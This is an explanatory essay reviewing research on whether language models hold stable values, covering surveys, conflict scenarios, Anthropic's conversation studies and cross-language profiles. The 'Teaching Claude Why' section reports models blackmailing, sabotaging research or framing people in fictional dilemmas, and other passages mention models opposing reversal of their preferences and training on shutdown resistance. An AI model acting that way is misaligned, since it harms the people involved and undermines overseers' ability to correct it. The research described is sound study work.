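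The questions came from 36 basic scenarios. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, so Achievement conflicts with Benevolence. In the plain version, the model read the story and had to say what the people in it should do and why. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much the response resembled that of someone who holds each of the two values. Its ratings correlated with those of three human raters at 0.75, about as strongly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other.

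After centring, six of the ten values moved in the same direction in at least eight models.

| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflict | Models with this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-Direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to pragmatic priorities. The size of the shifts partly depends on how they built the test. The scenarios set each value only against its opposites on Schwartz's circle, while the questionnaire doesn't set values against each other. Tradition's opposites were Self-Direction, Stimulation and Hedonism, and the last two scored low in nearly every model, so Tradition had fairly weak competition. Although Universalism's score fell, it still ranked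 second of the ten values in the conflict scenarios for GPT-5.2 and first for Qwen3-Max.

The researchers then gave the models a role in the same scenarios. In a dispute about a dam, for example, the model advised as either a strategist who wants to maximise state power or an environmentalist. The researchers expected a value to score highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role, and lowest when the role favoured the opposing value. This order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, compared with about 17 expected by chance. Four of the seven exceptions involved Universalism, which scored so high without a role that there was little room to raise it.

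The uniform order hides large differences between models. With no role, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −1.95 on Power and Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.41. In a role that favours power, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to −0.42, still below its own average for all values, while Gemini rose to +2.42. Both models shifted in the expected direction, but Gemini moved more than twice as far, so the effect of the role depends on the model.

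The models defended some values more strongly than others. The researchers told each model that critics consider a value harmful, and asked it to assess the criticism and discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o rated the replies from −2 (strong rejection of the value) to +2 (strong defence).

| Value | Average rating | Models that did not turn against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
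| Self-Direction | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |
| The other six | Below 0 | None |

Zhang and colleagues count the first four as comparatively protected, which overstates the case for Security, since half the models came out against it. Values that held up under criticism also didn't always hold up under other kinds of pressure. When the prompt described an emergency and required an immediate, binding choice, Self-Direction lost priority in seven of the ten models, while Security gained priority in all ten. The gain for Security is what one would expect from a sensible adviser, since an emergency is a fair reason to care more about security.

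In a side comparison, the researchers ran the tests on Qwen2.5-32B before and after post-training. Roles already moved its values in the expected order before post-training, which suggests that this flexibility comes from pretraining. Post-training reversed the effect of pressure on Hedonism and Stimulation, from raising their priority to lowering it. These findings are tentative because they come from only one pair of models.

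### Inconsistency or adaptation

The rise of Tradition in the conflict scenarios is probably sensible adaptation. In the questionnaire, each model had to compare portraits with its own operating principles. One portrait describes a person who thinks it important to be devout and follow their religious faith. A chat model has no faith to follow, so a low rating is appropriate. In the conflict scenarios, the models had to say what other people should do. An adviser with no religion could consistently give that portrait a low rating and tell a family to attend a grandparent's memorial rather than go on a beach holiday, because the custom matters to the family.

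One of Claude's results in the study by Trhlik and colleagues is harder to defend. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three settings. Either order can be argued for, since an AI system that copies itself might cause many deaths. But such an argument applies equally to a news article and a school essay, and it gives no reason to treat deaths in different regions differently. The utilities may have been close enough for a small shift to reverse the order, but there would still be no good reason for that shift.

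A defender of the model could reply that a vlog script expresses the vlogger's opinions. The vlog prompt in particular requires the first person, so the model is writing for someone else to speak, and its script is poor evidence of its own values, as a ghostwriter's would be. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The reply is more convincing for "cooler people" than for the value of a life, because few users who request a school essay would expect the format to affect whose death matters more.

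People's priorities also vary with the situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in value questionnaires and state which values should come first in realistic situations, such as family matters. The questionnaires predicted these priorities only weakly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. So a model whose questionnaire profile fails to predict its advice is not unusual by human standards. But the topics differed in that study, whereas Claude's priorities changed when the two outcomes stayed the same and only the kind of text differed.

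## What real conversations show

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments described so far, so they also decided how often each task appeared. A company that runs a chat service can instead label its model's replies to users, so that users determine the mix of tasks. Anthropic has done this twice with Claude, first in an April 2025 study that catalogued the values in Claude's replies, and then in a July 2026 study that compared three Claude models across 20 languages.

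### Thousands of values, many of them local

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about 90% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations and discarded those with mainly factual replies, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values shown in each remaining conversation's replies.

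A value here means any normative consideration that seems to have influenced a reply, whether or not the reply mentions it. For example, when a user complains that their job doesn't match the role they expected, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the mismatch to build new skills. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

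The resulting list had 3,307 values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. But three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations, or less than 0.04%.

Huang and colleagues compared how often each value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. "Historical accuracy" exceeded its expected count in discussions of controversial historical events by about 25 standard deviations. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but even a modest association can produce one in a sample of this size.

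Claude's values also varied with the user's. When users expressed authenticity, Claude often did too, and when they expressed deception, it tended to express honesty or ethical integrity. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly where the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy.

Some of this dependence on context comes from the labels. A reply about a skin cream can show accuracy, but hardly "historical accuracy". Autonomy likewise appears in the taxonomy as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education. Huang told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, that the focus on honesty and accuracy across very different tasks was a surprise. Claude's values seem to differ in every task when they are sorted under thousands of narrow labels, and seem much more uniform under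 a few broad ones. Any figure for how much a model's values shift therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided them.

### How 339 labels became four axes

Anthropic's 2026 study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. It then sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had set a subjective task, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of the 20 languages people use most on the site. A Claude model marked which of the 339 values were present in each conversation and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

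Each conversation thus became a row of 339 ones and zeros. To shorten the rows, the researchers used dimensionality reduction, which looks for labels that tend to appear together. Replies labelled "warm", for example, were often also labelled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous". Methods of this kind usually give each label a weight and add up the weighted labels:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

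Here x is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose that on one axis warmth and encouragement each have a weight of +1, rigor and accuracy each have −1, and all other values have 0. A reply labeled with warmth, encouragement and accuracy would score +1. Anthropic's real weights are less simple, but a small set of values dominates each axis, and about 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average.

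| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | Intellectual honesty, humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation |

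Some values count on two axes. Accommodation, for example, shifts a conversation's position towards both Deference and Brevity, so a habit of doing what the user asked without comment would show up on both.

The ends of an axis aren't always opposites either. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, notes that more deference went with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. A conversation that shows both ends can therefore fall in the middle of the axis, near one that shows neither.

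Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, so that a model wouldn't look warm merely because people brought it more personal problems. The adjusted positions measure how warm a reply is compared with the usual reply to that kind of request and user. Anthropic also measures the positions from the mean of all the conversations, so Sonnet 4.6's lean towards Deference means that it was more deferential than the average of these three models. It may still urge caution more often than it defers.

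### What the 15% refers to

According to The Decoder, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains between conversations after the controls. The other 85% consists of differences in the labels that the axes miss. For example, a reply may show patience or patriotism regardless of how warm, cautious, deep or candid it is.

Fifteen per cent is low for a summary but well above chance. If the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture about 1.2% of the variation (4/339). Yes-or-no labels are also crude, and mistakes in applying them add variation that no axis could capture.

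The 15% describes how well four numbers summarise a conversation, whichever model wrote the replies. It is not the share that depends on which model or language someone uses. The model's influence is a separate figure, and Anthropic's published averages are detailed enough to estimate it.

### A small gap measured very precisely

The table gives each model's average position in standard deviations from the overall mean. The last column is calculated from those positions, using the between-model share defined earlier. The three samples are about equal in size, and the total variance on each axis is 1 by definition.

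| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Between-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 to Deference | 0.09 to Deference | 0.24 to Caution | 2.8% |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 to Warmth | 0.10 to Rigor | 0.07 to Rigor (calculated) | 1.5% |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 to Brevity | 0.08 to Brevity | 0.23 to Depth | 2.6% |

For Deference vs. Caution, the share of variance that lies between models is (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²)/3, or about 0.028. The remaining variance, roughly 97%, lies between conversations with the same model. Anthropic doesn't give this percentage, but it describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations.

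The 0.07 for Opus 4.7 follows from the other two models' positions, because with equal samples the three must average zero. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 leans the most towards Rigor, but Opus 4.6 is further in that direction. Although the difference is too small to matter much, this axis supports Opus 4.7's reputation as the most rigorous of the three less than Anthropic suggests.

The gaps are small, but they aren't due to chance. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is 1/√103,000, or about 0.003. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ by 0.38 on Deference vs. Caution, which is nearly 90 times the standard error of a difference between two such averages.

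The same gap only weakly predicts which of two individual conversations is more cautious. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the figure is 51%.

### Why users notice the difference anyway

Claude.ai users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. Such impressions are compatible with a 3% share because people form them over many conversations. The next table, also a calculation, shows how often several Opus 4.7 conversations would be more cautious on average than the same number of Sonnet 4.6 conversations, if the conversations are independent.

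| Conversations with each model | Opus 4.7 is more cautious on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 97% |

A regular user could therefore describe the two models correctly after a few weeks and still be unable to predict what either would do next. Real users' tasks also vary, which adds variation that Anthropic's controls removed from the figures in the table. Someone who always asks for the same kind of help would see less of this variation.

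People also remember striking cases, and a small difference in averages makes a larger difference at the extremes. Under the same assumption of normality, 3.7% of Opus 4.7's conversations would lie at least two standard deviations towards Caution, about two and a half times Sonnet 4.6's 1.5%. These percentages are less reliable than the 61%, because scores that depend mostly on a few yes-or-no labels could easily be lopsided.

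Anthropic takes the match between the profiles and people's impressions as a sign that its method tracks something real. The Decoder objects that the profiles mostly match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the match isn't an independent check. Users' comments deserve more weight than the company's, but users also read reviews and launch announcements, which may influence their impressions. A blind test, in which people use two unnamed models and then describe them, would be more convincing.

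### The same request in Hindi and Russian

Using the same four axes, Anthropic compared languages and found that Claude's profile moved with the language of the conversation.

| Axis | Languages furthest towards the first end | Languages furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | English | Arabic |
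| Candor vs. Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution, and least on Deference vs. Caution and Depth vs. Brevity. The models differ more on those last two axes than on Warmth vs. Rigor. The language therefore matters relatively little to someone choosing a model for its caution, but it may matter as much as the model to someone who wants warmth.

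Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may come away with different impressions of how good it is. The company doesn't know what causes the differences. It has more training data for some languages than for others, so training for consistent values may work better in those languages. The kind of text also varies, and the model could express different values in a language represented mainly by professional writing.

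Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or it may be closer to its intended behaviour in some languages than in others. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, doesn't specify how values should vary by language.

Counting the faults named in matched Hindi and Russian replies to the business plan would help separate the two possibilities. If the Hindi reply lists the same faults as the Russian one in gentler words, and Hindi speakers are used to reading such words as criticism, both users learn the same thing. If the Hindi reply leaves out some faults, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice. Anthropic describes Claude's rigor in English and Russian as challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Those are differences in substance as well as manner,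 so at least part of the gap could leave some users with worse advice. The count would show how large that part is.

Evidence from other tests weakens the defence that Claude varies between languages because it adapts to what speakers of each language value. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with survey answers from the corresponding populations. The judgements varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise found that switching to the local language changed the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude without bringing them closer to those of local respondents. Neither result concerns tone or feedback on business plans, where Claude may be better adapted, but together they suggest that a shift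 between languages isn't enough to show that a model has learned what its users care about.

### How the labels, the sample and the controls affect the result

The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, applied the labels. It might recognise warmth more readily in its own style of writing, or read a stock polite phrase in Arabic as warmth when an Arabic speaker would see ordinary manners. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps the content fixed, so labels that change with the language point to a bias in the labeller or the translation. The company doesn't rule out remaining bias between languages, and the test can't show whether Sonnet 4.6 favours its own style. Having a model from another developer label the same conversations would help check for that.

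Unlike bias, random labelling errors add variation within every model, which makes the between-model share too low. If half the variance on Deference vs. Caution came from these errors, the true share would be about 5.7% instead of 2.8%. The choice of models probably lowers the share too. All three come from one company, and in dilemmas that Anthropic constructed elsewhere, models from different companies prioritized different values.

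Sampling 20 languages equally gives each one a weight of 5%, although people don't use them equally. This is a sensible way to compare languages, but the resulting average doesn't describe a model's typical conversation. Suppose Claude averages 0.30 towards Caution in English and 0 over all 20 languages with equal weights. If English made up half of real use, the average over real conversations would be about 0.14 towards Caution, a change as large as Sonnet 4.6's distance from the mean. Models may also react differently to a change of language, so ranking them for a particular market requires results for each pair of model and language.

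The controls matter most for whether one average can describe a model, because they remove part of the variation that makes an average misleading, although they are appropriate for comparing models, since users with different needs may choose different models. Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values depend heavily on the task and on the user's own values, and the 2026 study removes the effects of both before measuring the spread. If the controls accounted for 40% of the original variance on Deference vs. Caution, the models would account for 1.7% of it. The adjustment may also remove some of the models' own influence, since a warm reply early in a conversation can lead the user to express warmer values later.

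Subtracting the usual effect of a task also does not show whether the models react to it differently. Opus 4.7 is 0.38 standard deviations more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 on average. The gap could be 0.38 on every task. If half the conversations were about medicines and half about poems, it could also be 0.76 for medicines and zero for poems. A hospital or a publisher choosing between the two models would need to know which is true.

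## The case for a stable core of values

The strongest case for giving a model a single profile rests on the claim that its answers vary around a centre, even though they change with the persona, the task and the language. A person can similarly be curt in traffic and patient with children and still have one character. On this view, the centre stays the same across contexts and differs from one model to another, and answers return to it when someone tries to change them. An average would then estimate that centre, and the variation around it would show how the same values respond to different circumstances.

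Some of the results already described fit this view. Lee and colleagues found nearly the same order of values across hundreds of random personas. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's broad ranking of outcomes held when the writing task changed, although the exchange rates between outcomes shifted.

### Choices that fit one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues cite the consistency of a model's choices as evidence for a stable core of values. Suppose a model prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to ten dollars. If it has one ranking, it should also prefer the horse to the ten dollars. Preferring the ten dollars would make its choices circular. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of triples of options, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predicted other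 choices left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models.

Two further results suggest that the utilities describe more than answers to "A or B" questions. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activations with a linear formula, again more accurately in larger models. The model may therefore compute something like a utility before it answers, though the activations could instead encode how desirable people in general find an outcome.

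Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options (as "Red" and "Blue", for example) and placed the questions after long records of software repairs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. Both models come from the same developer, so the checks are weak evidence about the other 21 models. Strong correlations are also easier to obtain when the outcomes differ enormously in value. The 500 outcomes include receiving ten dollars and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which almost any respondent would rate far apart in every language. The correlation can therefore stay high even if outcomes of similar value change order.

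Larger models also agreed more with each other, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. This convergence supports the idea of a stable centre but weakens the claim that the centre distinguishes one model from another. If all large models had nearly the same utilities, a profile could describe each of them well but be useless for choosing between them.

### What the leftover inconsistency could be

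No model's choices fit a single ranking perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues account for the misfit by treating each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve. A good fit doesn't confirm this assumption about the inconsistency. The next table gives the probability that each of two invented models chooses outcome x over outcome y.

| Model | In news articles | In school essays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
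| Alder | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Birch | 95% | 45% | 70% |

If researchers pool the two settings, the formula describes both models identically, with the mean utilities of x and y about half a standard deviation apart. It is fair to call Alder's inconsistency random, but most of Birch's depends on what it is writing, so anyone who knew the setting could predict its choices better. To tell which kind of model they have, researchers can fit separate utilities for each setting and check whether these predict new choices better than the pooled ones do.

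The main experiment used one question format, so it contains little variation between contexts. Its results show that a model's choices are coherent within that format, but the same model could have a different coherent ranking in another context. For example, the researchers used one-line instructions to have Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, so changing the instruction gave the same model largely unrelated preferences.

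The treatment of order effects involves a similar assumption. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference, because the utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would improve the fit whatever the cause, since it removes a bias unrelated to the outcomes.

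### Comparing 106 models with 95,000 people

A much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, deliberately varied the context. The researchers asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each with 625 different backgrounds. The backgrounds combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, so every model gave about 150,000 answers. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and did the same for about 95,000 people from the survey's most recent wave.

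Each model then had a cloud of scores, one set for each background, and each country had a cloud with one set for each respondent. The researchers measured the distance between two clouds by how far one would have to move, and how much it would have to stretch or shrink, to match the other. For a single value and bell-shaped clouds, the formula is:

distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

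Suppose that on one value a model has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a country has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance between them is 0.09 from the means plus 0.01 from the standard deviations, or 0.10, so the difference in means accounts for 90% of it. In the data, across all ten values, the means accounted for about 91.9%. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. The researchers conclude that models have an intrinsic value system and that training has "crystallised" it around a centre outside the normal human range.

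The 91.9% is evidence that the centres differ, but not that a model's answers stay close to its centre, because the second term measures the difference between the two spreads, not their size. If the model and the country in the example both had a standard deviation of 0.3, the means would account for the entire distance, and the same would be true of any larger standard deviation they shared.

The study reports spread separately, as the size of an ellipse drawn around each model's scores on a two-dimensional map. Flattening ten dimensions into two distorts distances, so these figures are rough.

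| Model | Spread across backgrounds | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 1.505 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.065 | 1.066 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.064 | 1.146 |

The largest spread is more than seven times the smallest. An average therefore summarizes GPT-4.1-mini much better than it does Claude Opus 4.6, at least for these backgrounds. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, of the five models they tested, a Claude model was the most sensitive to context.

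The researchers defend the idea of a core but reject the single average as a description of a model, since a core can exist without being enough to predict what a model will say. They treat the values a model expresses as the sum of a baseline, a shift caused by the prompt, a shift caused by step-by-step reasoning, and a remainder. But they measure the baseline with an empty system prompt and no reasoning. Trhlik and colleagues found that a neutral prompt behaves like one more setting, so the researchers need to justify treating this baseline as the core.

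Prompts about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. Power, Stimulation and Hedonism were the most sensitive, while Universalism and Benevolence hardly changed. When told that critics considered a value harmful, models defended Universalism most strongly. If models have a core, it may therefore consist of a few values rather than a full profile of ten.

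The names of the values in this study need some caution. Stimulation ranked first for nine of the 12 commercial models listed, including GPT-4o, but Han and colleagues found that Benevolence ranked first for GPT-4o and Stimulation fifth. This may be partly because the researchers had five models vote on which values each survey question measured. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to Stimulation and Conformity, though Benevolence would be the more obvious choice by Schwartz's definitions. The researchers scored people the same way, so the distances between models and people are less affected than the names of the top values.

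### One respondent and a whole country

The researchers also describe models as more uniform than any human population. Eleven of the 21 models they compared had a smaller total variance than the least varied country. But a country's variance comes from many people who each answered once, while a model's comes from one network that answered under 625 backgrounds.

A single person would probably look uniform by this standard too. In the Dutch panel study, roughly half the variance in values came from the same people answering differently over the years, so a typical respondent's answers would have about half the variance of the whole panel's. A model whose answers vary less than a nation's may therefore still vary at least as much as one person.

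The scoring narrows the models' clouds further. For each question, the researchers averaged a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives a probability of 50% each to answers worth 0 and 1 therefore scores 0.5 every time, with no spread, whereas a population split evenly between the same two answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. Averaging over many questions reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

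The choice of backgrounds also affects the result, because adding strongly worded personas would widen the spread of every model's value profiles. For a fair comparison, researchers could give several hundred people the same questions with the same backgrounds, then compare each person's spread with each model's.

The finding that models have unusual centres is better supported. The average distance between two individuals in the survey was 0.527, and 20 of the 22 models listed were further than that from the human average. Some of this distance may come from the backgrounds, which the survey respondents never read.

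### How hard the values are to change

*Do LLMs Have Values?* uses the word "rigidity" for a tendency to return to the same stances despite attempts at correction. The first evidence it offers is weak. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed five times which emoji belonged to each tweet, and often repeated the same wrong answer. These are prediction errors rather than stances, and nobody tried to correct the models.

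The steering experiments are more relevant. The researchers tried to shift each of the ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, first with a prompt, then with step-by-step reasoning, and finally with further training. They counted a shift as successful if it was about as large as a typical difference between countries. A prompt alone was enough for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value, and for 17 of 20 on a second dataset. Tradition was the clearest exception, since it required further training in Llama and no method shifted it enough in Qwen. Resistance to correction therefore seems to depend on the value and the model, and most values in these two models were easy to shift.

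Mazeika and colleagues tested outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed, and found that larger models opposed reversals of strong preferences more than smaller ones did. The researchers note that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values. A model can rank such a future low and still change readily when someone trains it.

The same team showed how readily this can happen. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate an assembly of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's preferences. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of the training. These questions were new pairings from the same pool of 373 outcomes, so the test doesn't show how far the change would apply to unfamiliar outcomes. The model's political bias also fell visibly,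 which is some evidence of wider change.

### Where companies' models disagree

A core is useful for comparing models only if it differs between them. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They used the thousands of values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations to generate over 300,000 requests in which two of these values conflict. In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fair access, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

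The researchers scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour) and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, some models favoured a value that others opposed. In the scenarios with high disagreement, they counted how often each model expressed each value. Claude models most often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional depth. Other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, showed no clear pattern by company.

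Selecting scenarios in this way exaggerates the size of the differences. Suppose Alder scores 3 points higher than Birch on ethical responsibility in 23 of 100 scenarios and the two tie in the rest. The gap is 3 points in the selected scenarios but averages 0.69 points across all 100. But selection doesn't explain the direction of the differences, because if the models had disagreed at random, each would have come out ahead about equally often. The company patterns are therefore evidence of real differences in priorities, though they don't show how large those differences are in ordinary use.

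The labels add some doubt about the direction too, because the values came from Claude's conversations and most of the judges were Claude models, which may favour Claude's style.

This selection also helps explain why Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found models diverging while Mazeika and colleagues found them converging. The first study kept the scenarios on which models disagree most, and the second included many outcomes on which nearly everyone agrees. Models can agree that curing a disease is better than losing ten dollars and still disagree about internet prices. Neither set represents what users ask, so we can't use either to estimate the between-model share in real use.

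The stress test also raises doubts about how deliberate these priorities are. Companies train their models using specifications, which are documents that set out how the models should behave. In scenarios with high disagreement, all five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's specification at the same time 5 to 13 times more often. Many of these scenarios exposed conflicts between principles, such as assuming good intentions and refusing risky requests, and the researchers thought the models resolved these conflicts arbitrarily rather than consistently. A company's models may therefore have a recognisable average partly because its rules are clear in many cases, and may vary more where the rules conflict.

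### Whether training produces one core

If training gave a model a core of values, lessons learned in one context should change its behaviour in very different ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it acts on its own and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

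| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists them and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for something like a core. In those training examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice in a chat, yet the training changed what the model did when it acted alone. The model trained this way also did best on a broader set of automated tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

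The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Training on narrow examples generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated how much the model's values had changed.

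*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that, in small Qwen models, training with the reason for a behaviour generalised better than training on examples alone. The three behaviours tested were putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Boxing answers is a formatting rule, so broad transfer isn't enough to show that a model has acquired a value. The model may have learned a general instruction that applies in many places.

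Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now spends much of its time investigating unwanted behaviour, including which features of the context led to it.

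These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report both their most effective methods and some that did little, and they measured serious misbehaviour in older models. Lindsey is judging many attempts in general, including attempts to shape character, which involves far more than refusing to blackmail someone. The experiments are stronger evidence that training can carry over widely, but Lindsey's judgement is a reason not to assume that it usually does. To find out whether a particular value has become part of a core, a developer therefore has to test it in contexts that the training left out.

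Even the successful training left some differences that a single core wouldn't predict. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona.

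## Whether values belong to the model, the conversation or the persona

When a model answers "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think", it is unclear whether a value profile describes the trained network, the persona called Claude, or only the conversation in which the researcher asked. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. How it is resolved determines which answers belong in the same average. If the values belong to the network, answers from all its conversations count towards one profile, but if each persona has its own values, averaging over personas is more like averaging over several people.

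### The argument against values at the level of the model

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers and, separately, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argued that whatever has beliefs and desires in a chat is something smaller than the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe both positions and build on them. Applied to values, the combined argument has three premises and a conclusion:

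1. Something has values if and only if one coherent set of preferences predicts its behaviour well.
2. No coherent set of preferences predicts a model's behaviour well across all its conversations.
3. A coherent set does predict the behaviour of something smaller, such as the model within one conversation.
4. The values therefore belong to the smaller thing and not to the model.

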